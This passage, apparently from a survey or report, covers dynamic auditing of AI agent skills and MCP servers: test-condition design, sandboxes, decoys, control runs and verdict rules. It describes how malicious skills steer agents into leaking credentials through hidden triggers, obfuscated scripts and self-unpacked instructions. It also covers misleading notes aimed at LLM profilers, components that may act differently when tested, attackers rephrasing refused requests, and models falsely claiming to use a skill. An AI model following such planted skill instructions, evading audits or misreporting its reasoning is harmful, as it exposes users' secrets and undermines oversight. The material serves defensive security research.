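These results may not carry over to skills. AgentFuzz assumes honest developers and hostile users, so it can rely on class names to describe what the code does. In a component audit, the developer may be the attacker and can choose misleading names. Also, most of the vulnerabilities in the malicious skills described earlier were in SKILL.md, where the prose instructions have no call chain to trace.

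Auditors can also derive tests from tool definitions, which give each tool's name, description and parameters. For a remote MCP server, these definitions may be nearly all the auditor has. If a note-taking server offers an export tool with a free-text parameter for the destination, the auditor can test whether the agent ever sends notes somewhere the user didn't choose during ordinary note-taking.

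*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses tool definitions for a different purpose, which is to plan attacks during a test. Its system, VERA, builds tests from lists of 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments that it compiled from about 800 papers. These allow 286,440 combinations. VERA samples ten environments for each pairing of risk and method, then removes combinations that make no sense or repeat others, which leaves 39,078 test goals. Of these, 1,600 became executable tests. During a test, a controlling model receives the definitions of the available tools and plans an attack on the agent. It adapts the attack over up to ten turns, for example by rephrasing a request that the agent refused.

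An auditor of components could use VERA's turn-by-turn adaptation but not its hostile requests. If the tester talks the agent into doing harm, the trace provides little evidence about the component. RSA uses only ordinary requests, so any hostile instruction in the run must come from the skill or from material the skill leads the agent to.

### Combining conditions

An auditor may find a dozen conditions in a profile that could matter without knowing which ones must occur together. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many to test when each needs its own agent run. Combinatorial testing uses a much smaller set of tests that still covers every combination of values for any two conditions, or any three, and so on. Pairwise testing is the two-condition version.

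Six tests can cover every pair among ten conditions. The table shows one such set for the file organiser, using invented conditions. No condition holds in test 1.

| Condition | Tests in which it holds |
|---|---|
| The user asks for tidying | 2, 3, 4 |
| The folder contains auth.json | 2, 5, 6 |
| The agent has a record of an earlier session | 3, 4, 5 |
| The folder is a Git repository | 2, 3, 5 |
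| The folder has subfolders | 2, 3, 6 |
| The folder holds over 100 files | 2, 4, 5 |
| Some files are read-only | 2, 4, 6 |
| The agent has access to an email account | 3, 4, 6 |
| The request mentions a deadline | 3, 5, 6 |
| A second skill is installed | 4, 5, 6 |

Each condition holds in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two conditions hold in the same three. Two sets of three from five tests must overlap, so any two conditions hold together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition also holds at least once without the other. Neither holds in test 1, so the tests cover all four combinations of the two conditions.

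Suppose a stealthier organiser sends credentials only when the user asks for tidying, auth.json is present and the agent has a record of an earlier session. The first two conditions occur together only in test 2, which has no earlier session, so the six tests never trigger the leak. They miss 30 of the 120 possible sets of three conditions. No six tests could cover every set, because three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations.

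The auditor can measure this gap. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to calculate the share of such combinations that an existing set of tests covers. The six tests here cover 660 of the 120 × 8 = 960 three-way combinations, or 69%. A set of 13 tests published in LogiGear Magazine, a software-testing publication, covers all 960.

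Knowledge of the component can achieve the same result with less effort. Three of the six tests contain no tidying request, so they probably never exercise the skill. If the auditor includes the tidying request in all six and varies only the other nine conditions, test 5 combines auth.json with the earlier session. The leak then depends on only two of the varying conditions, and pairwise testing is guaranteed to include that combination.

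Ordinary combinatorial testing assumes that the same input gives the same result. That isn't true of agents, so each test needs repeated runs. At three runs per test, as in the earlier worked example, six tests take 18 runs and 13 take 39.

The best data on how many conditions a trigger is likely to need come from conventional software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, testing every pair of conditions could have found 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions accounted for more than 70% of failures, and no failure required more than six. Pairwise testing did worse on planning software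 for a NASA spacecraft, where it found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

Kuhn and colleagues found no failure that needed more than four to six conditions in any of the software they reviewed. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore treats four-way to six-way testing as very strong assurance. Covering every combination of t yes-or-no conditions takes at least 2ᵗ tests, so four-way coverage needs at least 16 tests and six-way coverage at least 64. Running each test three times would take at least 48 and 192 agent runs, respectively.

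These figures describe accidental faults, whereas an attacker can deliberately add conditions until tests stop finding the behaviour. Adding too many would defeat the attacker's purpose, since a leak that needs eight rare conditions will seldom happen. Pairwise or three-way testing is therefore a sensible way to look for careless behaviour and simple attacks, but there is no comparable data on deliberate triggers in skills.

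Kuhn and colleagues add that the method relies on variables with few distinct values and may not work for behaviour that depends on a sequence of events. Both limits apply to agents. A condition such as "the folder contains a credential" groups a fake SSH key with auth.json, although the organiser's rule distinguishes them. A tutorial on the method by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, lists timing and the grouping of values among the remaining difficulties.

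Test conditions also need to cover sequences of interactions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed 83 places in the code that AgentFuzz had classed as safe and found one real vulnerability. The agent stored the attacker's text during one interaction and passed it to a dangerous function only during the next. A list of yes-or-no conditions covers this only if someone thinks to include "the agent has already handled this text once".

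Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) note in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* that bugs that depend on indirect factors, such as the state of the surrounding system, tend to need more conditions at once to trigger them. Combinatorial tests can find these bugs reliably only if the indirect factors are present during testing. For a skill, stored memory, other installed components and connected accounts therefore belong on the list of test conditions along with the user's request.

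### What the profile leaves out

A combinatorial design can only combine conditions the auditor has listed, and a language model usually produces that list by reading the component. If the model doesn't flag the organiser's rule as odd, nothing prompts RSA or SkillSentry to test it.

SkillSentry's results vary with the model it uses. Li and colleagues ran it with several models on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark of harmful and clean skills. SkillSentry's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged skills that are harmful, ranged from 82% to 96%. The researchers attribute the spread mainly to how the models interpret the contract, although the experiment didn't isolate that step.

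Using a second model doesn't automatically help. When one model generated the tests and another judged the traces, the average score across three benchmarks was 74%, compared with 94% when the same model did both. Li and colleagues say part of the reason is that the two models may apply different versions of the contract. Having two models each write their own profile would be a more direct remedy for blind spots, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would find more together.

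The profiler also reads text that an attacker may have written. Lan and Xiao assume that the attacker can't compromise RSA's own models or alter its evaluator. Without doing either, an attacker could add a note to a skill that describes the skill's transfer rule as a harmless test fixture. If the profiler relied on that note, it would leave the rule out of the tests.

Some attackers hide the evidence. Lan and Xiao describe a skill called report-brief-sync that is presented as a tool for tidying report notes. Its helper script assembles the path to the agent's login file, and the address it sends the file to, from fragments, so a search for the complete path or address would find neither. The script acts only if the input contains words such as "continuity" or "archive". RSA still caught this skill because its test followed the documented workflow, which led the agent to open the helper script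 and recognise what it did.

Test conditions can't be derived from the package when the harmful content isn't in it. A script may download its instructions during the run, and the operator of a remote MCP server can change the server's behaviour after the audit. In either case, SkillSentry has no harmful text to cite. It reports a test as unresolved if the run doesn't reach the suspected behaviour, but it has no equivalent verdict for behaviour that nobody suspected.

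Known attack patterns narrow the search further. RSA's templates describe previously seen attacks, and its memory favours triggers that have already worked. The memory can also record malicious behaviour that earlier tests missed, but only after someone has found it by other means. VERA adds a new risk category only when at least five papers or attack scenarios support it, which keeps out poorly supported ideas but delays the inclusion of new attacks.

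A tool that checks for too few dangerous functions can miss many vulnerabilities. In AgentFuzz's comparison with an earlier tool, LLMSmith, the earlier tool missed 25 of 35 known vulnerabilities, 16 of them because it checked for only three dangerous functions. AgentFuzz checked for more functions and missed one vulnerability. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues compiled the 35 vulnerabilities from the two tools' findings, so if both tools left out a type of dangerous function, the comparison wouldn't count the resulting vulnerabilities as misses.

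## Preparing the environment and reaching the behaviour

After an auditor chooses the test conditions, someone has to build them in the sandbox, and the agent then has to reach the suspected step. If either part fails, the trace can look much like that of a harmless component.

### Why the right request can still fail

Suppose an auditor has found the file organiser's rule and asks the agent to tidy a folder. If the folder is empty, the agent reads SKILL.md, lists no files and reports that there is nothing to do. If the folder contains auth.json, the run gets further but may still stop early. If the skill sends files by email, the agent needs an email account. If a script first requests a list of files to "review" from a server and gets no reply, it may exit before it opens anything. If the rule applies only from the second session onwards, the agent needs a record of the first.

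If a run stops because there is no server to connect to, the trace may show a failed connection but not what the script would have sent. Many harmless scripts leave the same record.

Real malicious skills often depend on a download that the test environment lacks. In *MalSkillBench*, 609 of the 703 skills from ClawHub are built to deliver malware, usually through the fake prerequisites described earlier. If the host has since removed the file, the agent gets an error instead of the malware a victim would have received.

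Auditors need a separate verdict for runs that never reached the behaviour being tested. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a suspicion "refuted" only if the run demonstrably reached the suspicious operation, the monitoring was complete and the predicted harm did not follow. If the run times out or the agent never activates the skill, the result is "inconclusive". SkillSentry's "unresolved" verdict serves the same purpose.

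### Prepared files, fake credentials and substitute services

Before the agent starts, RSA creates the files and folders that the task lists, along with any mock credentials and stored state the test needs. For example, a test of what a skill does with the agent's memory needs something in that memory. RSA switches on only the skill under audit.

Zhao and colleagues put fake credentials where a static scan predicts the skill will look. Their scanner, SCS, traces a path from a sensitive source, such as an SSH private key, to a point where the data could leave the machine. They then place a synthetic key at the expected location and give the agent an ordinary job in a private code repository. The key contains a value unique to that run, so if the value appears in an outgoing request, the auditor knows which skill took it and when.

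SCS picked 2,473 candidates from 66,157 ClawHub skills. After running them and reviewing the static and runtime evidence by hand, Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 as malicious. The runs were only supporting evidence for the reviewers' decisions, so we can't infer from the 627 how often the prepared environments reached the behaviour.

Accounts and outside services are harder to fake than files. RSA replaces some applications with small programs that give fixed replies. If a skill calls gog, a command-line tool for Gmail, a mock gog answers and records the call. RSA has similar substitutes for some macOS commands. These substitutes play no part in the verdict, but they give the skill something to call, so the trace shows how the skill tried to use the application or command. For the email skill that secretly copies every message to an attacker, a substitute could record the extra recipient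 without any message leaving the sandbox.

Fixed replies make runs easy to compare, but they cover only the cases the substitute's author thought of. A skill that waits for a message from a bank will keep waiting if the fake inbox doesn't contain one. SkillSentry instead uses a language model to simulate the environment. The model can answer calls that nobody wrote code for, but it may return something the real service never would.

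An auditor can also connect real tools. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes GrantBox, a sandbox that runs ten real MCP servers with a total of 122 tools for services such as email, Notion and cloud infrastructure. GrantBox was built to test whether agents resist hostile instructions, but an auditor of MCP servers would face the same set-up work. Adding a server takes little more than its source address, its set-up and start commands and its environment variables. Setting up the services behind the servers takes longer. For a server that manages Alibaba's cloud, for example, someone still has to set up the cloud environment and its data. Zhang and colleagues list simulated replies as future work.

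GrantBox can quickly rebuild its container after a damaging run. This restores the files in the container but not a cloud database that the agent has deleted.

### Repairing a run that failed

Prepared environments often have faults on the first attempt. When an RSA run fails before it reaches the intended part of the skill, a language model diagnoses the failure, chooses a repair from a short list and runs the task again. A fixed budget limits how long this process can continue.

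| Repair | What RSA changes |
|---|---|
| Revise the task | The request, the guidance for running it or the prepared files |
| Revise the preparation | Only the files in the workspace or home directory |
| Expose the scripts | The agent can find the skill's main scripts from its workspace |
| Extend the time limit | The run gets longer to finish |
| Switch the image | The sandbox starts from a different local environment |
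| Make scripts executable | Permission errors no longer block them |
| Allow network access | The skill can go online, if the task explicitly requires it |
| Stop | Nothing, and RSA keeps the current attempt |

Some of these repairs only fix the test, but others can create an execution path that doesn't exist on a user's machine. If a publisher shipped a script without permission to run, a user's agent would hit the same error as in the sandbox, although it might find a way round it. If RSA makes a script easy to find, an auditor can no longer tell from the trace whether the agent would have found it unaided. The auditor should record the repairs next to the finding, so that a report that a skill uploads credentials also states whether its script had to be fixed first.

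The repair loop works best when the failure is visible, such as a missing file or a permission error, because the repair model then has something to diagnose. It has very little to diagnose when a script finds nothing to do and exits normally. If the trace still doesn't support a confident judgement, RSA's verdict is "uncertain".

### Adding one decoy to a matched environment

SkillSentry builds two versions of the environment for each test. The first, the ordinary world, contains only what the task requires. The second, which Li and colleagues call the honey world, starts from the same state and adds the smallest extra resource that the test plan needs. This decoy is unrelated to the user's task and carries a unique mark, and SkillSentry monitors it for access and changes.

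For the file organiser, the ordinary world might be a project folder containing some source code, and the honey world would be the same folder plus auth.json. Because only one file is added, any new behaviour probably comes from that file. Filling every folder with a dozen kinds of fake credential could save the auditor effort, but it would be hard to tell which file caused any change in behaviour, and a folder full of passwords might lead even a harmless agent to start looking at them. The next section explains how SkillSentry runs both worlds with and without the skill to check what caused the new behaviour.

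Contact with a decoy doesn't by itself count as a violation. For example, an agent might open auth.json only to see what kind of file it is.

The decoy also has to fit the behaviour, as it did in the test of the skill oura-briefing. According to the skill's documentation, its cleanup helper asks for confirmation before deleting temporary files, but the helper actually deletes everything in the skill's temporary folder and cache without asking. Skill Vetter, a scanner that has a language model read the whole package, relied on the documentation and rated the skill normal with a confidence of 0.95.

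In a fresh sandbox that folder may well be empty, in which case the command would delete nothing and leave no change for a monitor to record. SkillSentry therefore put synthetic files in the folder, ran the task and never confirmed the deletion. With the skill switched on, the helper accessed two of the synthetic files and deleted files from the folder. With the skill off, the files stayed in place. SkillSentry repeated the deletion test and got the same result.

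A careful reader of the script could have spotted the missing check without running anything. But reading could not show whether the agent would ask the user before calling the helper, which would also have kept the promise. The run showed that the agent did not ask, because the files disappeared without anyone's agreement.

Mission Control, another of Li and colleagues' cases, advertises a read-only monitoring dashboard but includes a set-up helper that makes a shared log directory writable by every user of the machine. This behaviour depends on the directory, so SkillSentry created one, ran the helper and detected the change in permissions. Li and colleagues describe the helper as optional, so the case does not show how often an ordinary monitoring request would lead an agent to run it.

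Decoys aren't always necessary. The EmotionWise skill sends the user's text to an outside service and returns emotion scores, as advertised. While handling such a request in an ordinary environment, it also read local files and credentials and ran two shell commands. An auditor who starts with the ordinary environment can catch a skill like this before building a special one. But SkillSentry's average F1 score across two benchmarks fell from 96% to 85% without decoys, so a fair number of its verdicts seem to depend on them.

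### Instructions that a skill writes for itself

Some skills add to their own contents during a run. For example, a skill might unpack a second set of instructions on first use and tell the agent to follow them. The agent would then be following instructions that the auditor has not read.

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDetonate, an auditing system that treats everything a skill writes into its own folder as part of the skill. A layer between the sandbox and its files monitors every read and write. When a file of instructions appears in the skill's folder (recognised by an extension such as .md), SkillDetonate feeds the text back into the same agent session, and the agent carries it out as if it had come with the package. The layer tracks the file itself, so the file still counts as the skill's own even if one program writes it and another reads it.

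Ji and colleagues tested this feature on malicious skills packed so that the real instructions appeared only during the run. SkillDetonate detected 95% of them with the feature and 30% without it. The feature made no difference on the unpacked versions. The same researchers wrote the packing tool and the detector, so the test shows that the feature handles the kind of packing it was designed for.

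Feeding instructions back can also distort a run, because the agent might never have opened the new file by itself. If a harmless skill saves its notes as .md files in its own folder, the agent could treat old notes as instructions. This seems to have caused little trouble in practice, since SkillDetonate wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless skills in the benchmark.

When something in SkillDetonate's sandbox reads a file listed as sensitive, such as an SSH key or a .env file, the monitoring layer returns a short marker like "#data1" instead of the contents. The model receives only the marker, so if the marker appears in a later command, that value must have come from the sensitive file. A program that compresses or encrypts the data would hide the marker, so SkillDetonate assumes that everything a program writes after reading a marked file carries the secret.

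It raises an alarm if marked data goes to an address outside a trusted list. It also raises one if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

The markers keep real secrets out of the sandbox, but they don't look like credentials. A script that requires a login token in a particular format would probably stop with an error when it received "#data1". Zhao and colleagues' synthetic SSH key, placed where a real one would be, may get such a script further if the key has the right format. If a file is neither part of the skill nor on SkillDetonate's list, the monitoring layer reports that it doesn't exist. If auth.json were missing from the list, the file organiser would have nothing to send.

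### When the agent reads the instruction and does nothing

Even a complete environment won't expose harmful behaviour if the agent won't take the harmful step, as Ji and colleagues found when they ran SkillDetonate on real malicious skills. They started with the 703 skills from *MalSkillBench* and kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. SkillDetonate detected 87.6% of these in their original form and missed about 77.

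Ji and colleagues sorted every miss by cause. In most cases, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out, so there was no behaviour to observe. Other skills needed something the sandbox lacked, such as a working server, an API key or an account, and did nothing without it. A few ran past the 900-second limit.

The environment probably matters more than this ranking suggests. Ji and colleagues excluded 81 skills before the analysis because their sandbox could not reproduce what those skills do. They regard these as engineering problems and describe their detection rate as a lower bound. But an auditor with the same sandbox would miss those 81 skills, and counting them as misses lowers the rate to about 78%.

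The skills are also less varied than one would expect from their number, because two accounts published 569 of the 703 (81%). If one publisher's usual wording leads an agent to refuse, the agent may refuse dozens of near-identical skills, and the analysis counts each refusal as a separate miss. The mix of causes could be quite different in a registry with a wider range of attackers.

Ji and colleagues attribute the agent's inaction to a limitation of natural language. It seems to depend at least as much on the agent they used, a DeepSeek model in a coding harness called opencode. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues described earlier, agents given the same tampered skill files varied widely in how often they acted unsafely.

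An agent may fail to act because it recognises the instruction as harmful and refuses. It may also decide that a condition in the instructions doesn't apply, or that the user's request doesn't need that step. A refusal with a stated reason gives the auditor something to investigate, but a skipped step may leave nothing in the trace except that the agent opened the file.

The skill report-brief-sync, described earlier, shows how much the treatment of refusals can affect the verdict. In RSA's test, the agent recognised that the helper script would send out its login file and refused to run the script, and the trace contains no network request. RSA labelled the skill "harmful blocked", which counts as malicious, because Lan and Xiao want the label to describe the skill rather than what happened by chance in one run. Zhao and colleagues' rules would make the same run inconclusive. SkillSentry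 couldn't report a violation either, because it requires a completed effect and doesn't count attempted actions or the agent's own account.

RSA's choice makes sense for a user whose agent is less cautious than the one in the test. But the verdict then depends on someone's reading of the script, so it has all the weaknesses of a static scan. The obvious next step is to run the same test with another agent.

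Time limits cause fewer misses, at least when they are generous. SkillDetonate took 153 seconds per skill on average, so a much shorter limit would probably have cut off many of its runs. Some of the skills that Liu and colleagues flagged but did not confirm contained dormant or incomplete code that did nothing malicious at runtime. Short runs can't distinguish dormant code from code that doesn't work.

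### Getting past a reluctant agent

Ji and colleagues suggest several remedies for the agent's inaction but have not yet tested them. Each remedy makes the behaviour easier to reach and changes what a positive result means.

Repeating the run distorts the least, because each run is still an ordinary use of the skill. It helps only if the agent sometimes follows the instruction. The auditor should report how often the behaviour occurred, because readers can easily mistake a leak in one run out of ten for a leak in every run.

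The auditor can also vary the request to reach steps that the agent would otherwise consider unnecessary. For example, an agent asked to "tidy this folder" may skip a set-up step that it would run if asked to "set up the organiser and then tidy this folder". This approach fails when the wording itself persuades the agent to act, as when it tells the agent to run every script in the package. An auditor can limit this problem by starting with the mildest wording and making it more explicit only if the agent doesn't reach the step.

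Ji and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal, a "force-execution agent". They would train a model to follow every branch of a skill's written instructions, much as some malware-analysis tools force a program down paths whose conditions don't hold. The agent would not refuse, so far more of the skill would run.

Forcing an agent to follow every branch would also ignore the conditions that keep a harmless skill safe. For example, a cleanup skill might include instructions to delete temporary files only if the user agrees. An agent that follows every branch deletes them regardless, and the result looks just like oura-briefing. The agent might also follow both the macOS and Windows steps in the same run, which no real user's agent would do. A finding from a forced run is therefore best treated as a lead. The auditor can use it to identify which condition to create, then test whether an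 ordinary agent shows the behaviour under that condition.

A component may behave differently when it detects a test, so a clean run in a sandbox does not guarantee clean behaviour on a user's machine.

### Realism, safety and reach

A sandbox that more closely resembles a real machine lets auditors reach more of a skill's behaviour, but it also lets that behaviour do more damage. Auditors have handled this trade-off in quite different ways.

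In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested each skill once, for up to 300 seconds, in an isolated container with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. They instructed the agent to treat the skill's files as untrusted and to use only harmless dummy inputs. It had to skip any unsafe instruction, record what it had skipped and why, and carry on. The harmful step should therefore never happen, and much of the evidence consists of actions the agent declined to take.

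The scoring separates what happened from what the agent only reported. Each suspicious pattern starts at 40, 70 or 100 points, depending on its severity, and the system adjusts the score for the quality of the evidence. A total of 35 or more counts as malicious. An action that the monitors recorded keeps its full score. For an intention that was not carried out and lacks enough support in the skill's files, the system multiplies the score by 0.55 and caps it at 30, so even the most severe pattern can't reach 35 by itself. If the agent blocked a dangerous action that the system can trace to a specific line or command in the skill, the score is at least 85.

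This works well when the instruction is explicit. One skill in the study contained a command to upload data to a bare IP address, which is suspicious even if the command is never run. The approach works less well when the harm depends on a later step, because if the agent skips a download, the auditor learns nothing about the program it would have fetched.

The same gap can cause harmless skills to be flagged as malicious. The skill research-lookup, which the benchmark labels benign, has an installation step that downloads and runs a script from the vendor's website. The sandbox rules forbid running unknown remote code, so the run could not show what the script does. The evidence from the run scored only 27.5, but the language models that made the final decision still classified the skill as malicious, partly because of the installation command. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that this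 case may not explain their other false alarms.

SkillDetonate lets its agent carry out harmful steps and connects its sandbox directly to the internet. It uses markers in place of real secrets, so there are none to steal, but any malicious program the agent downloads really runs. The container helps protect the auditor's own machine, but it does much less to protect other people's machines if the program sends traffic to them. Using substitute services instead of the real internet removes that risk, but the audit then misses any behaviour that depends on a reply the substitutes can't give.

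For most audits, it seems sensible to start with substitutes and add realism only where the trace shows that a run stopped for lack of it. If a skill stops because it can't log in to a mail server, the auditor can create a disposable account with invented messages and try again. The auditor then has a reason for each addition and knows what the skill could have damaged.

Preparing an environment for each of thousands of components takes a lot of work. Ji and colleagues want the field to share a standard test environment with fake network services, fake credentials and reproducible images, as malware analysts already do with sandboxes such as Cuckoo. A shared environment would spare each auditor much of the set-up and make results easier to compare. But because it would be the same for every component, an auditor testing the file organiser might still have to add auth.json by hand.

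## Deciding whether the component caused what was seen

A trace can show that a credential left the sandbox without showing why. The skill may have caused the transfer, the agent may have made it unprompted, or the user's task may have required it. The auditor has to distinguish between these explanations before calling the skill harmful.

### Why targeted tests invite false accusations

Targeted tests make it harder to tell whether the component caused a behaviour, because the auditor deliberately puts sensitive things within reach, and an agent may open a decoy such as auth.json with or without the file organiser. This would happen less often in a generic suite, because most of the folders contain no credentials.

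Many harmless skills also do the things a targeted test looks for. According to *MalSkillBench*, scanners that rely on language models tend to flag benign skills that have good reasons to install helpers, run shell commands or request tokens. For example, a client for an online service has to read its own access token. A document formatter has no good reason to search for other programs' tokens, but its trace may look much like the client's.

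A test can also force a skill into a situation that never arises in normal use. *SkillSpec* (2026) looks for mistakes in skills rather than malice, and examines the false alarms that remained after sandbox testing. Of the false alarms about code, 49.7% came from testing code in isolation, on a path that the skill's normal workflow rules out. A language model sorted the cases, so the percentage is approximate. An auditor who runs a suspicious script directly could get the same kind of false alarm.

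### Four runs for each test

Li and colleagues' SkillSentry runs each test four times to find out what the skill contributes. The agent does the task once with the skill and once without it in both the ordinary world and the honey world, which adds the decoy. The task, agent and budget stay the same, and the two runs in each world start from the same state.

For the file organiser, the results might look like this (the outcomes are invented):

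| Environment | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world: source code only | The agent sorts the files | The agent sorts the files |
| Honey world: source code and auth.json | The agent opens auth.json and sorts the files | The agent opens auth.json, sorts the files and sends auth.json to an outside address |

SkillSentry first compares the two runs within each world and removes any completed effect that also occurs without the skill, unless the skill changes the effect's target or outcome, or the final state of the environment. In the honey world, this removes the opening of auth.json and leaves the transfer. SkillSentry then compares the remaining effects across the two worlds. The transfer occurs only in the honey world, so it depends on the decoy. If the organiser had also sent out a source file in the ordinary world, the auditor would know that the organiser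 doesn't need a credential to start sending files.

The control run is less informative when the task tells the agent to run the skill's own script. In the Mission Control case, the shared directory's permissions didn't change when the skill was off, but that was almost guaranteed because the set-up helper that changes them is part of the skill.

A difference between the runs isn't necessarily harmful either, since people install skills to change what an agent does. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) compared runs with and without skills for checking blockchain programs. In six of seven agent configurations, the skills produced a statistically significant change in the agent's reasoning or mix of actions.

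Chance can produce a difference too. Suppose an agent opens auth.json in 20% of runs whether or not the skill is on. In a single pair of runs, the chance that it opens the file only with the skill is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Repeating the pair helps only if the auditor also requires consistent results across pairs. The table compares three rules for judging three pairs, using this agent and an organiser that leaks in 60% of runs but never in the controls.

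| Pairs that must show the difference | Chance of blaming a harmless skill | Chance of catching the real leak |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 40.7% | 93.6% |
| At least two | 6.9% | 64.8% |
| All three | 0.4% | 21.6% |

With only three pairs, no rule does well on both counts. More runs would let the auditor compare how often the effect occurs with and without the skill. SkillSentry also guards against one-off accidents by repeating suspicious operations, as it did with the deletion in oura-briefing.

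*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for a stricter control. To claim that something in an agent's history caused an action, researchers should restore the state just before the action and continue the same agent with only that part of its history changed. For the organiser, the auditor would stop the run after the agent has listed the folder, then continue once with the transfer rule in the agent's context and once without it. If only the first continuation sends auth.json, the rule itself caused the transfer. SkillSentry's control removes the whole skill from the start, so the two runs may already have diverged by the time anything suspicious happens. The stricter control requires a sandbox that can save and restore both the agent and its environment.

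Asking the agent why it acted takes much less effort but is unreliable. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) gave language models 200 easy logic problems along with a relevant skill. Eight models solved every problem with or without the skill, yet all eight consistently presented their answers as using it.

### Whether the task needed the effect

After the comparison, a language model that Li and colleagues call the dynamic verifier examines each remaining effect. It requires evidence that the effect occurred only with the skill and that content in the package explains it. A tool result or a change of state must also show that the effect was completed.

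Some findings then go to a review of legitimate use, which checks whether the advertised task needs the effect and whether the effect stays within reasonable limits. This review can downgrade a finding but can't create one. SkillSentry reports "unsafe" if the skill caused at least one completed effect outside the capability contract. It reports "no verified violation" only if every required test finishes without such an effect.

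A control run can't answer this last question, as a PowerPoint skill examined by Zhao and colleagues shows. The skill's instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script after editing a presentation, and the script uploads the file to a third-party server. A control run would show no upload, and the upload does complete when the skill is used, but both would also be true of a legitimate backup skill. This skill is suspect because it advertises presentation editing, which doesn't require sending the user's file to a third party.

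EmotionWise, the emotion-scoring skill described earlier, is harder to judge. The agent read local files and credentials only with the skill switched on, but Li and colleagues don't say which credentials. If they were only the skill's own key for the service, comparison with the control run would show the same difference even though the access was legitimate.

### False alarms when a step is missing

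Li and colleagues measured the false-positive rate, the share of harmless skills flagged, with each step removed in turn:

| Step removed | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15% | 2.33% | 3.24% |
| Control runs | 8.00% | 12.00% | 10.00% |
| Dynamic verifier | 18.18% | 50.00% | 34.09% |
| Review of legitimate use | 8.00% | 12.00% | 10.00% |

The direction of these changes makes sense because, without control runs, SkillSentry attributes actions to the skill even when the agent would have taken them anyway. Without the verifier, an attempted action counts as much as a completed one, and without the review, ordinary use of a privileged tool can count as a violation.

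The sizes of the effects are much less certain, because the ablated versions seem to have been tested on very few harmless skills. On MalSkillBench without the verifier, the reported precision and recall are consistent with 19 correct detections among 21 harmful skills and one false alarm. The 50% false-positive rate would then mean one false alarm among two harmless skills. The SkillTrustBench figures are consistent with two false alarms among 11 harmless skills. Pooling the two benchmarks gives 3 false alarms in 13, or 23%, whereas averaging their rates gives 34.09%.

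The false-alarm rates in the other two ablations are consistent with 25 harmless skills per benchmark, so each 10.00% is probably five false alarms in 50. If the true rate had stayed at 3.24%, five or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the full system's rates can't come from sets of 25, so they may not be directly comparable with the ablations' rates. SkillSentry also caught fewer harmful skills without the review of legitimate use, which is odd because that step can only withdraw findings, so removing it shouldn't reduce detections. The table supports keeping all three steps, but not ranking them by importance.

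Lan and Xiao describe no control run for RSA, which wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless skills, or 8 of 50 without its stored knowledge of attacks and past mistakes. An evaluator can learn from past false alarms that a harmless pattern is common, but it can't learn from them what the agent would have done without the skill in a particular case.

### When the agent refuses to run the harmful step

The skill report-brief-sync, which is disguised as a tool for tidying report notes, could receive any of RSA's four verdicts, depending on what happens in the run. Only the "harmful blocked" row describes what happened in the test.

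| RSA verdict | Meaning | Run of report-brief-sync that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Benign executed | The agent finishes the task with no side effects relevant to security | The agent runs the script without reading it, on notes that contain no trigger word |
| Harmful blocked | The agent recognises harmful behaviour and refuses | The agent reads the script and refuses to run it |
| Harmful executed | The trace contains harmful actions | The agent runs the script on notes containing "archive", and the login file leaves |
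| Uncertain | The trace is incomplete or unclear | The run times out before the agent opens the script |

In the test, RSA prompted the agent to inspect the documentation and run the documented script. This led the agent from SKILL.md to the helper script that contains the harmful branch, and reaching that script is enough for the skill to count as malicious under RSA. SkillSentry requires a completed effect, so the same run would leave SkillSentry's test unresolved.

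The argument for RSA's rule is that if only completed effects counted, the most cautious test agents would produce the fewest findings, which could understate the risk to users with less cautious agents.

But agents also refuse harmless requests. If an agent refuses to run a legitimate backup script because the script reads private files, an evaluator may take the refusal as proof of harm. A completed effect is easier to check and harder for a publisher to dispute. Anyone can repeat the oura-briefing test and see whether the files disappear, whereas a dispute over report-brief-sync would depend on how its code is interpreted. The weakness of SkillSentry's rule is that "unresolved" protects users only if the registry doesn't treat it as a pass.

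Truong-Le and colleagues take an intermediate approach, using the scoring system described earlier. Support from several independent records raises the score of an observed action by 15%. If the system can trace an instruction to a specific part of the skill but the agent never carried it out, the score normally falls to 70% of its starting value, so a pattern of medium severity drops from 70 to 49. A language model then weighs the score with the other evidence and gives the verdict. The agent's statement that it refused to send credentials doesn't count as evidence that it sent any.

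When Truong-Le and colleagues added this runtime evidence to a model's reading of the skills, false alarms fell from 21 to 5 among 60 harmless skills. They have not tested how sensitive the results are to the weights. Two thirds of the skills counted as harmless in their full collection came from a public list without an independent security check, so some of the alarms counted as false may be correct.

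A registry can get most of the benefit of both rules by recording what the skill contains separately from what happened in the run. A completed and repeatable violation justifies removing the skill. If the skill contains a harmful branch that the agent refused to run, the registry is justified in withholding approval until someone has reviewed the code or tested the skill with another agent.

### Following the data

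Ji and colleagues' SkillDetonate uses its markers to follow sensitive data through a single run instead of comparing runs. Its alarm for leaked data goes off only when data from a credential reaches an untrusted address, so reading the credential and opening a network connection are not enough.

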